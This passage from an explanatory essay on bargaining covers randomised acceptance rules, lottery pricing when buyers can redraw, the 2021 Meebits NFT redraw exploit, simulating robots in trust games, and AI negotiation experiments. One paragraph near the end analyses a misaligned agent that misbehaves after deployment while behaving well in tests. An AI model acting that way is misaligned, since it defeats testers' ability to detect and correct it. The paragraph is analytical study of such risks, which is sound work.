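In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If Ana thinks the fair split is $5 each and Ben thinks it is $6 for him and $4 for her, he gets $5 and she gets $4. That wastes $1, where the random rule wastes $1.67. But the scheme requires a deal that the parties can shrink, and in the ultimatum game Ana can only say yes or no. Another commenter objected that Ben's own share under this scheme doesn't depend on how much he allows Ana. He loses nothing by declaring that her fair share is $1, so the slightest spite or error could lead him to do it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, he loses a little with each step away from fairness, which is the purpose of the "just under".

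A comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects instead that a fixed threshold of $5 would get the same offers, and that publishing the odds only encourages optimists to gamble on a low offer. The first claim is correct if the proposer maximises his average payoff. The random rule is worth using only when the proposer honestly disagrees with Ana about what is fair, or is mistaken about what she considers fair.

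That disagreement is also the main problem for the rule, which takes the fair split as given. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, a formula that divides a joint gain according to what each party contributes, and in this game it gives $5 each. Real deals are seldom so symmetrical, and attitudes to fairness differed between groups in CORE Econ's experiments. Yudkowsky replies that the two sides needn't agree, as long as neither can gain by exaggerating its own fair share. They still lose deals, and they lose more the further apart their views of the fair split are. This reply fails when restarts are possible, because a proposer who exaggerates can then expect to profit.

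Ben might also commit first. He could announce that his agent will offer $2 whatever Ana's policy is, and leave her to roll her dice. Yudkowsky would have her roll them anyway, and would treat a stubborn responder the same way. Faced with a robot that someone designed to reject anything below $9, a proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time, so that building such robots doesn't pay. (A responder who could restart that proposer would get the $9 in about two tries.)

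In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but doubts that a policy of this kind is enough to ensure that they do. It works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts to it. But Ana's agent ignores Ben's commitments so that he can't exploit it, and DiGiovanni asks why Ben's agent wouldn't ignore hers for the same reason. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), two agents can lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of a resource, and nothing guarantees that their strategies will be best responses to each other. Random acceptance would make conflict less likely, since an agent that considers half fair would still accept the 70% demand about five times in seven, but it wouldn't stop the other agent from making that demand.

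At least one person has tried the rule at work. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recounts how an employee of a financial technology company told their boss before a pay review how likely they were to stay after each possible result. The probability was 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, so the employee could have rolled again or ignored the result. The employee had offered to decide the outcome with a hashed seed, a scrambled number that the boss could have checked later, but the company didn't think it was necessary.

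## Random goods sold to buyers who can draw again

A seller can also fix the price and randomise what the buyer gets, as with packs of trading cards or video game loot boxes. Like a random price floor, such a sale can fail if buyers can redraw. Economists have worked out how much redraws can cost the seller, and in May 2021 a buyer redrew to exploit a sale of digital collectibles.

### One ticket or many

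In the model of Briest and colleagues, a *lottery* is a price together with a probability for each item. The buyer pays the price whatever he draws, and he sometimes gets nothing if the probabilities add up to less than one. Under the *buy-one* rule, each buyer picks a single lottery from the seller's menu, while the *buy-many* rule lets him buy as many as he likes. Each lottery he buys is drawn independently, and he can throw away anything he doesn't want.

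They show why the rule matters with a single item that the buyer values at 1. He can have it for certain at a price of 1/2, or he can buy a half chance of it for 2^(−t), where t is a whole number. If he can buy only once, the sure sale leaves him 1/2 better off and the ticket leaves him 1/2 − 2^(−t) better off, so he pays the 1/2. But t tickets together cost t × 2^(−t) and all fail with probability 2^(−t), so they leave him better off by

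1 − (t + 1)2^(−t).

This equals 1/2 when t is 3 and is larger when t is 4 or more. If the item is worth $100 to him and t is 10, the sure sale costs $50 and a ticket costs just under ten cents. Ten tickets cost him 98 cents, and the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If he buys them one at a time and stops when he wins, he spends about 20 cents on average.

### Why sell lotteries at all?

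A seller who knows the demand gains nothing from lotteries with one item, even if each buyer buys only once. But with several items, she can use lotteries to separate buyers who care which item they get from buyers who don't.

Suppose Ana runs a theatre that plays on Friday and Saturday and always has empty seats. A third of her customers can come only on Friday, and another third only on Saturday. Each of these customers would pay $100. The rest can come on either night but would pay only $40. If Ana just sets a price for each night, she earns the most by charging $100 and losing the flexible customers. She then makes $200 from every three customers, one of each kind.

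Ana could add a $40 ticket for a random night, which the flexible customers will buy. The ticket would give a Friday customer a half chance of an evening he values at $100, leaving him $10 better off on average. To keep him from buying it, she has to lower the price of a chosen night to $90. She then earns $90 + $90 + $40 = $220.

If customers can buy again after they see which night they got, a Friday customer can keep buying $40 tickets until one is for Friday. He needs two tickets on average, so he pays $80 on average instead of $90. The Saturday customer does the same, and Ana is back to $200.

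Some lotteries still work when buyers can draw again. If the flexible customers would pay $60, Ana can charge $60 for a random night and $100 for a chosen one. Buying random tickets until one is for Friday would cost $120 on average, so nobody tries it, and she earns $260. Without the lottery she could earn at most $220, by charging $100 for Friday and $60 for Saturday.

### How much lotteries can earn

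Briest and colleagues credit earlier economists with the idea of selling lotteries over different items. One of them, Thanassoulis, had found gains of less than 10% in his two-item examples and left open how large the gains could get. If buyers buy only once, the gains have no limit. For any factor, there is some population of buyers from whom the best lottery menu earns more than that factor times what the best item prices earn.

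The number of items this takes has come down over time. The 2009 proof works for four or more, although the paper's abstract says more than four. *Pricing lotteries* (2015), the journal version, lowers this to three. Chawla, Teng and Tzamos (2019), in *Buy-many mechanisms are not much better than item pricing*, credit Hart and Nisan with showing that two are enough. (The 2009 paper also proves that lotteries over two items can at most triple revenue, but that bound covers only menus in which every ticket delivers one of the items.)

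The 2009 construction uses a long series of buyer types, each half as common as the one before it and willing to pay twice as much. Each type also prefers its own mix of items, and the seller offers it a lottery whose odds match that mix, priced at a small fixed fraction of what the type would pay. The mixes differ enough that a buyer would do no better with another type's lottery, even if it were free. Since the doubled price offsets the halved numbers, every type brings in the same average revenue. Adding types makes the mixes more similar, so the seller has to charge a smaller fraction, but with four or more items the number of types grows faster than the fraction shrinks, so total revenue still rises. Revenue from an ordinary price for an item gains less from the added types, because doubling that price roughly halves the number of buyers who can afford it.

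The menu depends on buyers not coming back. Assadi, Kher and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Buy-Many Mechanisms Are Not Much Better Than Bundling*, note that one ticket on such a menu can cost four times as much as another for slightly better odds. A buyer would rather buy the cheaper ticket two to four times.

Once buyers can do this, the best lottery menu earns at most on the order of log n times as much as the best item prices, where n is the number of items. This bound grows slowly, since doubling n adds only a constant to log n. Briest and colleagues proved it for buyers who want only one item. Chawla and colleagues extended it to all buyers for whom an extra item never makes a bundle worth less. They call a menu *Sybil-proof* if nobody can save money by splitting a purchase into several. The term comes from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one party posing as many.

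Both proofs start from the fact that any ticket with a reasonable chance of an item limits what people will pay for that item. If a $2 ticket gives a one-in-ten chance of a lamp, buying tickets until one wins costs $20 on average, so nobody will pay more than $20 for the lamp. Each item's fallback price is the lowest average cost of winning it by buying the same ticket repeatedly.

Chawla and colleagues compare each ticket's price with the sum of its items' fallback prices, each weighted by the odds of getting that item. A ticket can't sell for more than this sum, because the buyer could put together the same contents one item at a time. It also can't cost less than 1/n of the sum, because no item contributes more to the sum than the ticket's price. The fallback prices are therefore never too low and are at most n times too high.

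The seller can now drop the lotteries, post the fallback prices and multiply them all by the same factor, picked at random from 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. With 1,000 items, there are about ten factors to pick from. For any ticket that a buyer used to buy, one of these factors brings the cost of its contents to between half the ticket's price and the full price. If the seller picks that factor, the buyer can still afford the same contents, and she earns at least half of what he used to pay if he buys them. But he may now prefer something much cheaper, and the main step in the proof is to show that she still earns enough when he does. At least one factor must earn as much as the average over all of them, as with the coin toss between two posted prices, so the seller doesn't need to randomise.

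Even when buyers can come back, lotteries can earn the seller more than item prices. Briest and colleagues constructed populations of buyers in which lotteries earn on the order of log n times as much, so the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. But the unlimited gains disappear, and they were already sensitive to small changes in buyers' values. *Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (Chawla, Teng and Tzamos, 2020) shows that a tiny percentage change in values can turn an infinite optimal revenue into a finite one when buyers buy only once, whereas a small enough change has only a small effect on revenue when they can buy repeatedly.

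### A limited number of purchases

Most buyers won't come back a thousand times, so Assadi and colleagues studied buyers who can make up to k purchases. They illustrate the effect of repeat purchases with a coffee shop where nothing is random. Coffee costs $2, a bagel costs $4 and the two together cost $8. A third of customers want only coffee, a third want only a bagel, and the rest value the coffee at $4 and the bagel at $6. If this last group can visit only once, they are willing to pay the $8. If they can queue twice, they buy the items separately for $6, and the shop's average revenue falls from $4.67 to $4 per customer. Chawla, Teng and Tzamos, in *Buy-Many Mechanisms*, observe that every known example of a very large gain relies on similar overpricing of combinations.

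The seller's best revenue never rises with k, because a menu that withstands k purchases also withstands fewer. In the desk sale, a second draw helped Ana only because she had chosen a poor floor. When a buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of its parts, the best menu's advantage over a single price for the whole collection is no longer unlimited once k reaches the number of items, n. The single price then earns at least the best menu's revenue divided by a factor on the order of n². When k is somewhat below the square root of n, the gap between the two can still grow exponentially with n. So a seller with many goods may gain a lot from a complicated menu even if buyers can return a few times. These are worst cases over all possible populations, though, and a real shop may see much smaller differences.

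### Tickets and price floors

In a lottery, unlike a sale with a random price floor, the buyer knows the price but not what he will get, and he pays even if he doesn't like it. The seller therefore collects money for every redraw and can set a price that makes redrawing unattractive, as Ana did with the $60 ticket for a random night. In the desk sale, by contrast, she collected nothing from Ben for the offers her agent refused.

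This protection depends on the payment being final. If theatre customers could cancel after seeing which night they got, they would all cancel and buy again until they got the night they wanted for $60. Ana would then earn $180, less than she could earn without the lottery. The Meebits sale let buyers cancel in the same way.

### The Meebits sale

In May 2021, Larva Labs, the company behind the CryptoPunks digital collectibles, launched a series of 20,000 blocky 3D characters called Meebits. Each was a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique entry on the Ethereum blockchain that shows who owns it. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, created or "minted" the tokens and picked at random which one each buyer got. The public price was about 2.5 ETH, Ethereum's currency. People who owned a CryptoPunk, or an older token called an Autoglyph, could mint one Meebit for each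 and pay only the network's processing fee, known as gas.

Some Meebits had rare features and were worth far more than others. The company's website showed a Meebit's features only after someone had minted it. But the website drew on a public file, which one buyer used to work out which token numbers were valuable, according to Hasu and Agnihotri's (2021) review of NFT launches for the investment firm Paradigm.

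He still couldn't choose his number, so he wrote a contract to buy for him. *Analysis of the Meebits exploit* reproduces its few lines of code. The contract mints a Meebit, using a CryptoPunk he had bought for the purpose, and looks up its number in a list of rare ones. If the number isn't on the list, the contract aborts the whole transaction. If it is, the contract pays the miner, a network operator, 1 ETH for adding the transaction to the blockchain.

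The buyer, who called himself 0xNietzsche, made more than 300 attempts and aborted most of them, according to CryptoSlate's *Ultra-rare Meebit NFT minted via exploit sells for $765,000* (2021). In less than an hour he had Meebit #16647, one of the very rare "visitors". He listed it for 300 ETH and soon sold it for 200 ETH. He then bought another CryptoPunk to try again, but he did not get a second rare token before Larva Labs stopped the minting, less than three hours after he started.

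Hasu and Agnihotri put the cost of each check at about 0.03 ETH. At the exchange rate implied by CryptoSlate's figures, that is about $115, so 300 attempts would have cost about 9 ETH, or $34,000. The buyer put his fees at roughly $20,000 an hour, which fits that total if he kept going for a little under two hours. His profit is less clear. Hasu and Agnihotri report about 400 ETH, which is hard to reconcile with a single sale for 200 ETH. In a tweet he later deleted, the buyer claimed to have made 50 ETH and five of the cheapest CryptoPunks.

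Redrawing was very cheap compared with the prize. At 0.03 ETH an attempt, trying for a 200 ETH token is profitable on average if more than one draw in about 6,700 is that good. A buyer who had to pay 2.5 ETH for each draw, and couldn't resell the common tokens for anything, would need more than one in 80.

Larva Labs responded by pausing the free minting and all trading in its own marketplace. It then had CryptoPunk owners prove ownership with a signed message, and minted their Meebits for them through a function reserved for developers. This worked because a buyer can't abort a transaction that someone else sends. But owners now had to trust Larva Labs not to redraw.

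Security researchers had already noticed the flaw in a contest to find bugs in the contract, held from 29 April to 1 May. Code4rena's *Larva Labs Meebits* (2021), the contest report, is dated 30 June, after the exploit. It lists a medium-severity finding that buyers could keep testing the draw until they got the number they wanted. The recommended fix was to give out the tokens in numerical order. Because the list of features was public, this would have replaced redraws with a leaked draw, since anyone could wait until a rare number was next and then rush to buy it. Hasu and Agnihotri describe a similar race in More Loot, a later collection whose buyers could look up the rare numbers and mint them directly. All the rare ones were gone after a few blocks, the batches in which the network processes transactions.

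### Why aborting a purchase is a restart

If any step of an Ethereum transaction fails, the network undoes the whole transaction and keeps only the fee. This normally protects buyers from paying for a token they never receive. The Meebits buyer exploited this rule by choosing when his transaction would fail.

When his contract requested a Meebit, the Larva Labs contract marked his CryptoPunk as used, drew a number and returned that number to his contract. The transaction had not finished, so his contract could check the result and still cancel the purchase. Cancelling put the Meebit back into the pool and made the CryptoPunk eligible for a free mint again. Like Ana's agent after a restart, the Larva Labs contract had no record of the attempt.

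Aborting helped only because the next attempt could produce a different number. In *Understanding the Meebits Exploit*, jalil asked other developers on a forum how the trick worked, and one of them quoted the formula. The contract computed its number from a counter, the buyer's address, and the current block's time and mining difficulty. Aborting a transaction restores the contract's records, but time still passes, so an attempt in a later block got a new draw.

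The buyer also needed the list of rare numbers to tell a good draw from a bad one. Larva Labs could have stopped him by keeping the features secret until the sale ended. Ana can't protect her price floor this way, because Ben learns that the draw suits him when her agent accepts.

Someone in jalil's thread proposed selling only tokens worth less than the fees for redrawing them, or banning wallets that aborted too often, but conceded that an exploiter could switch wallets. A seller can't count on the fees either, because an exploiter may be able to redraw for free. By October 2021, Hasu and Agnihotri had pointed out that he could use Flashbots, a service that passes transactions privately to miners, and pay only if he got a number he wanted.

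### Paying first and drawing later

A better remedy is to take the payment in one transaction and make the draw in a later one. The buyer pays and receives an unopened token. His contract has no result to check, because nobody has drawn a number yet. By the time of the draw, his contract can no longer reverse the payment, so he has to keep whatever he gets. Hasu and Agnihotri recommend a gap of at least one block between payment and reveal. A longer gap also guards against the network replacing its most recent blocks, which could undo the payment.

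The gap doesn't help if the buyer can abort the draw. Suppose he opens the token by sending a second transaction that computes a number from the current block. His contract could check the number, abort if it is a common one, and try again later with the token still unopened. He would have paid once and could redraw as often as he liked. To prevent this, either someone else has to send the second transaction or its result must not depend on when it runs. In jalil's thread, a developer who had worked on Chainlink, a service that supplies smart contracts with random numbers, described a design in which the buyer's transaction only requests a number and an outside service delivers it in a separate transaction.

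A miner who was buying a Meebit could also redraw, by discarding a block in which he had drawn a common one. He would give up the reward for that block, but a rare enough token could be worth many times as much. Splitting the sale into two transactions doesn't stop him if the random number still comes from the block, so the Chainlink design gets the number from outside the block and has a contract verify it.

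The two-step sale works for Meebits because the buyer pays for every draw. Requiring a binding offer from Ben before Ana's agent draws its floor would not stop him from redrawing. He never wanted to withdraw an offer that succeeded, and after a refusal he still has his money and can make the same offer in a new session. To stop him, Ana has to make the refusal final, charge him for each offer, or make sure the next session uses the same floor.

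## Simulating a robot before playing against it

In the sales so far, copies of an agent have mostly helped the buyer at the seller's expense. But someone who can test an agent beforehand may also be more willing to trust it, which can benefit both sides. Kovařík and colleagues, whose rock-paper-scissors robot appeared earlier, found that this mutual benefit depends on whether the test reveals the agent's next move or only the probability of each move.

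In their model, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay a fixed cost to simulate the robot first. (Alice corresponds to Ben in the earlier examples, and Bob to Ana.) With *mixed-strategy simulation*, she learns how likely the robot is to take each action. With *pure-strategy simulation*, she learns which action it will take this time, even if it chooses at random. Either way, she then plays her best reply, breaking ties in Bob's favor. Bob must choose his robot without knowing whether she will simulate it.

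What Alice can learn by simulating Bob's robot depends on when Bob randomises. If the robot picks rock, paper or scissors at random as it plays, Alice learns only from mixed-strategy simulation that each move has a one-in-three chance. Bob could get the same frequencies by building three robots that each play a single move and sending one at random. But then Alice could learn the move from either kind of simulation, because the robot she examines can play only one. Ana would have the same problem if she drew her price floor in advance and wrote it into a program that Ben could copy.

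### The trust game

The paper's main example is a loan. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000, which Bob can use to make a $40,000 profit. If she trusts him and the robot cooperates, they split the profit. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Once Bob has the money, he does better by defecting, so without simulation Alice walks out.

Suppose that pure-strategy simulation costs $2,000. If Alice always simulated, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could save the $2,000 by trusting him blindly. But if she always trusted him blindly, he would defect. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time. At that rate, a simulation saves Alice $2,000 on average, which equals its cost. She simulates 80% of the time and trusts him blindly otherwise, which makes defecting earn Bob the same $20,000 on average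 as cooperating. Alice earns $17,600 on average.

If simulation cost half as much, Alice would still simulate 80% of the time, but Bob would defect half as often. In their 2023 paper, which covers only pure-strategy simulation, Kovařík and colleagues show that this pattern holds generally, except at a limited number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly. They also prove that, leaving aside games with certain ties, cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in any *generalised trust game*. A generalised trust game is one in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if Bob could bind himself to one action.

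Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't rescue the loan. If the robot cooperates with probability r, lending earns Alice an average of

20r − 100(1 − r) = 120r − 100

thousand dollars. She will lend as long as r is at least 100/120, or 83.3%. (The paper prints 83.5%.) A robot that always cooperates is therefore more generous than it needs to be. If Bob expects her to simulate, he can send one that cooperates 83.3% of the time, and raise his own average from $20,000 to $33,333.

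To earn back the $2,000, Alice needs a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time. But once she has simulated, she has spent the money whether or not she lends, so Bob has no reason to keep the rate as high as 85%. Alice can foresee that simulating would lead only to a loan worth nothing to her, so she doesn't pay to simulate. Without simulation, Bob would defect, so she walks out. Bob would be better off if she could see his robot's next move.

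### Lending on safer terms

Alice does better if she can also trust Bob partially, for example by registering her business where taxes are higher but the banks are more secure. If the robot then cooperates, each of them gets $10,000. If it defects, it takes only $25,000 from her. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted Bob fully or partially.

Partial trust earns Alice an average of 10r − 25(1 − r), or 35r − 25, thousand dollars. Full trust earns her 120r − 100, which is better when r is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. (The paper gives 88.3%, next to a misprinted formula.) Bob won't go below this rate, because Alice would switch to partial trust, which is worth much less to him.

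At 88.2%, either kind of trust earns Alice $5,882 on average, which leaves her some money to spend on simulation. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects. When simulation costs $2,000, he sends the defecting robot 8% of the time, and Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200. This equilibrium holds as long as simulation costs less than about $4,760.

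A similar result (Theorem 5.4) holds for other games with several levels of trust if Bob gains enough from cooperating under full trust and some lower level offers Alice a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Here the ratio is 20 to 100 for full trust and 10 to 25 for partial trust.

A robot that can see Alice's move can take this advantage away by defecting on every partial loan and cooperating on 83.3% of the full ones, so that she again has no reason to simulate. More generally, Theorem 5.1 states that if the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, and never gives a reply when another would be better for both players, mixed-strategy simulation can't create an equilibrium that improves on the old ones for both. Bargaining agents normally see an offer before they answer, but the theorem doesn't cover Ana's price floor, because her agent refuses some offers that would leave both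 sides better off.

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when the players must agree on one of several deals and each prefers a different one (Theorem 5.9). Even where it helps, Alice walking out remains an equilibrium. Deciding whether it helps is NP-hard (Theorem 4.2), which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently, and there is probably no such method.

Pure-strategy simulation can be worse for the players than mixed-strategy simulation. Suppose they could run a business together, and Bob would lock his share of the profits behind a random four-letter password. Pure-strategy simulation would reveal the password to his partner, so he would refuse to go into business with her. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely. The 2023 paper used this example to show that simulation can hurt both players, and the later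 paper built on it to construct games in which only mixed-strategy simulation helps them (Theorem 5.11).

### If Alice can also redraw

In both kinds of simulation, Alice learns about a robot that she will face once, but she can't reject its draw and ask for another. The later paper leaves simulation by "multiple, stochastic samples" to future work, but samples from a test copy would only help her estimate how likely each draw is. The following extension, which is not a result of either paper, lets her reject draws.

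Let u(a, s) be Alice's payoff when she plays a and the robot draws s. Before costs, the two kinds of simulation and the new option are worth the following to her:

- **Mixed-strategy simulation:** the highest average of u(a, s) that she can get from a single action a.
- **Pure-strategy simulation:** the average over the draws s, when she plays the best action for each one.
- **Free redraws:** the highest u(a, s) for any action and any draw that the robot sometimes makes.

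Pure-strategy simulation is worth at least as much to the exploiter as mixed-strategy simulation, because she can fit her action to the robot's draw. Free redraws are worth at least as much as a single pure-strategy simulation, because she can wait for the draw that pays her most instead of getting the average over draws. If each draw costs c, she should stop at the first one worth at least V to her, where V is the payoff at which another draw would improve her result by c on average. V is also her expected payoff after subtracting the cost of the draws.

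For the robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time in the original trust game, the averages before costs are:

| What Alice can do | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the probabilities | $0 | $33,333 |
| See the draw | $16,667 | $16,667 |
| See the draw and redraw for free | $20,000 | $20,000 |

At $2,000 a draw, she needs 1.2 draws on average and ends up with $17,600. A single pure-strategy simulation at the same price would leave her with $14,667.

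Bob also gains when Alice can both see the draw and redraw it, because every attempt then ends in a deal. In the desk sale, however, free redraws left the seller worse off once Ben had more than a few.

If Alice can't see the draw and can only cancel a bad result, she may need many tries to match a pure-strategy simulator. In rock-paper-scissors, if she always played rock and cancelled any round she didn't win, she would win 56% of games with two tries and 98% with ten.

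Restarts also change the advice about when to randomise. A robot that can only play rock does so after every restart, so Alice gains nothing by restarting it, but a single simulation reveals its move. A robot that randomises as it plays hides its next move from a mixed-strategy simulator, but Alice gets a new move each time she restarts it. Bob therefore needs his robot's move to stay the same after a restart without being revealed by a simulation.

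Repeated runs can also work against the agent if it has to pass all of them. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a tester who may run an agent several times and deploys it only if it never misbehaves. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 points for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving well, and nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Suppose it can't tell tests from deployment. With exactly one test, it does best to behave well 56% of the time. With nine tests, it does best to behave well every time. Ben's case is different because he needs only one good run to get his price.

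### The Adversarial Offer

A seller can also make money by predicting a buyer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't take, and both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. On average, whichever box he takes is therefore worth 75 cents, and he loses 25 cents.

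A buyer who follows *causal decision theory* buys one anyway. He judges an action by what it can cause, and nothing he does now can change what is in the boxes. He knows that at least one box contains $3, so before he decides, he must think at least one of them is 50% or more likely to be full, which makes its expected value to him at least $1.50. A buyer who follows *evidential decision theory* treats his choice as evidence of what the seller predicted, and buys nothing.

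The seller's predictions need to be only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. A box still looks worth at least $1.05 to the buyer, and she makes 5.5 cents per sale on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

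In a second version, the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

### What a coin does for the buyer

These offers assume that the seller can predict the result of any coin the buyer has. If the buyer had a coin the seller couldn't predict, he could use it to choose between the boxes. The seller would then be right only half the time, and the buyer would gain 50 cents on average.

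Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never makes him prefer the coin. He would consider tossing it only if the boxes looked equally good, and even then he could choose alphabetically instead. An extra cent in one box may break the tie. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a similar complaint about Carl, a causal decision theorist trying to avoid Death, who has predicted which of two cities Carl will be in. For $1, Carl could buy a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping. He declines because he is so unsure where he will go that he already thinks his chances are about even.

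The seller can also predict that the buyer will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. She is then in the position of a mixed-strategy simulator. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, a buyer who tosses the coin and buys a box loses his dollar. But a buyer who suspects that the boxes are empty may buy nothing, so she can't rely on this to make money.

In a stronger version, the seller watches the buyer and empties both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause the loss, so under causal decision theory he should not toss. He faces the original offer again and buys a box at an average loss of 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that a seller who can detect a toss is less realistic than one who can predict a choice.

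Penalties for randomising go back to the first published discussion of Newcomb's problem, by Robert Nozick in 1969. In that puzzle, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Nozick specified that she puts nothing in the closed box if the player randomises. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers this rule unmotivated, and about as odd as penalising players who use logarithms.

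Neal also shows that a predictor can be fairly accurate about people who randomise. Suppose half the players take one box with probability 80% and the other half with probability 20%. A predictor who can tell which group a player belongs to will be right 80% of the time without predicting the individual coin tosses. Similarly, if the buyer in the Adversarial Offer picks the first box three times in four, a seller who knows those odds will be right 75% of the time, so randomising protects the buyer only if his odds are close to even.

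In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of causal decision theory in which an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying either box fails this test, and so does buying nothing, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents. If she can, the problem has no stable solution, though Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. Like the coin, this defence depends on the seller being unable to predict the outcome.

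The condition may fail if the seller predicts the buyer by running a copy of him. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers an offer in which the seller puts $3 in whichever box the copy doesn't take. If the buyer and the copy toss separate coins, the buyer gains 50 cents on average. If they share a toss, the money is always in the other box and he loses $1 every time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, since an adversary would need more than the source code to predict them. This doesn't help the buyer if the seller's copy includes his random seed.

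Shared randomness can help when the programs want to cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that decide what to do by running each other, and proves that a common source of random numbers lets them sustain some outcomes they otherwise couldn't.

Even a fair and independent coin wouldn't protect a buyer whom the seller could restart. She could put $3 in one box, cancel the sale whenever he picked it, and restart him until he picked the empty one. This would take two tries on average, and she wouldn't have to predict his choice.

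## AI agents that bargain in markets and benchmarks

The examples so far assume that Ben works out his best offer and that Ana's agent never sells below its floor. Agents built on language models don't reliably do either, and recent experiments show how far they fall short. Some of these experiments also include repeated runs of the same negotiations, which give a first idea of how much Ben might gain from a restart.

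### Four runs of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 company employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each participant about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the participants.

The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. Only one run counted, and the participants didn't learn which until the end. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Two runs, including the one that counted, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

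Across the four runs, 161 items sold at least twice. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Each price came from a single negotiation, so nobody can say how much of the $27 difference was due to the model and how much to chance.

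Chance matters more to Ben than differences between models, because a restart gives him the same model again. The main text of the write-up doesn't report how much prices varied between runs with the same model, but one of its tests allows a rough estimate. Anthropic compared 44 items that Opus sold in one of the mixed runs and Haiku sold in the other. The Opus price was $3.64 higher on average, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1.1% of the time. For 44 items, those two figures imply that the price differences had a standard deviation of about $9, much larger than the average difference.

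Suppose the differences follow a bell curve and would vary as much with the same model in both runs. A buyer who could pick the cheaper of two runs would then save about $3.60 on average over taking a single run. That is more than the $2.45 that buyers gained from having the better model. The $3.60 figure probably overstates the saving from restarting a single negotiation, because the runs also differed in things such as which model the buyer had and who else was bidding.

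None of these owners had a random floor, but the prices their agents agreed to still varied from run to run. Ben might therefore gain from restarting Ana's agent even if she never randomised anything, and she might not notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals.

Telling an agent to bargain harder didn't help much. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

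### A new seed with the same floor

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. The agents buy their stock from suppliers, and each supplier has a hidden price floor for every item. A program makes all of a supplier's pricing decisions and a language model only puts them into words, so an agent can't talk a supplier into selling below its floor.

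When a negotiation over an item ends, the agent's next offer to that supplier starts a new one with a new random seed. The new seed changes the supplier's opening quote and the random part of its decisions to accept or walk away, but not its floor. An honest supplier never sells below its floor, so the lowest price the agent has paid is an upper bound on the floor, which later deals can lower but not raise. If the agent has paid ¥130, ¥118 and ¥125, the floor is at most ¥118, and the agent has little reason to offer more than that next time.

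If the supplier redrew its floor each time, the ¥118 deal would show only that the floor was sometimes that low. The agent might need several restarts to find such a floor again, but it could find a lower one.

A buyer can still gain from restarting a negotiation when the floor is fixed. A supplier may randomly reject an offer above its floor, and a buyer who repeats the offer in new sessions may eventually get it accepted. This can bring the price down to the floor but no further. Repeating offers also takes time in the benchmark, where each message uses 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day.

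The models rarely refused a deal. Of the 12,060 negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal, 72 of them because the agent refused. In a further 10.9% of negotiations, the agent left partway through and did not return.

The models did bargain prices down within a negotiation. One supplier quotes ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75 and has a floor of ¥101.27. An agent that accepts the quote gets about half of the range between the market price and the floor. Across all deals with honest suppliers, the models' average share of that range went from 60% (Kimi K2.6) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7). For this item, that would mean paying about ¥141 and ¥120.

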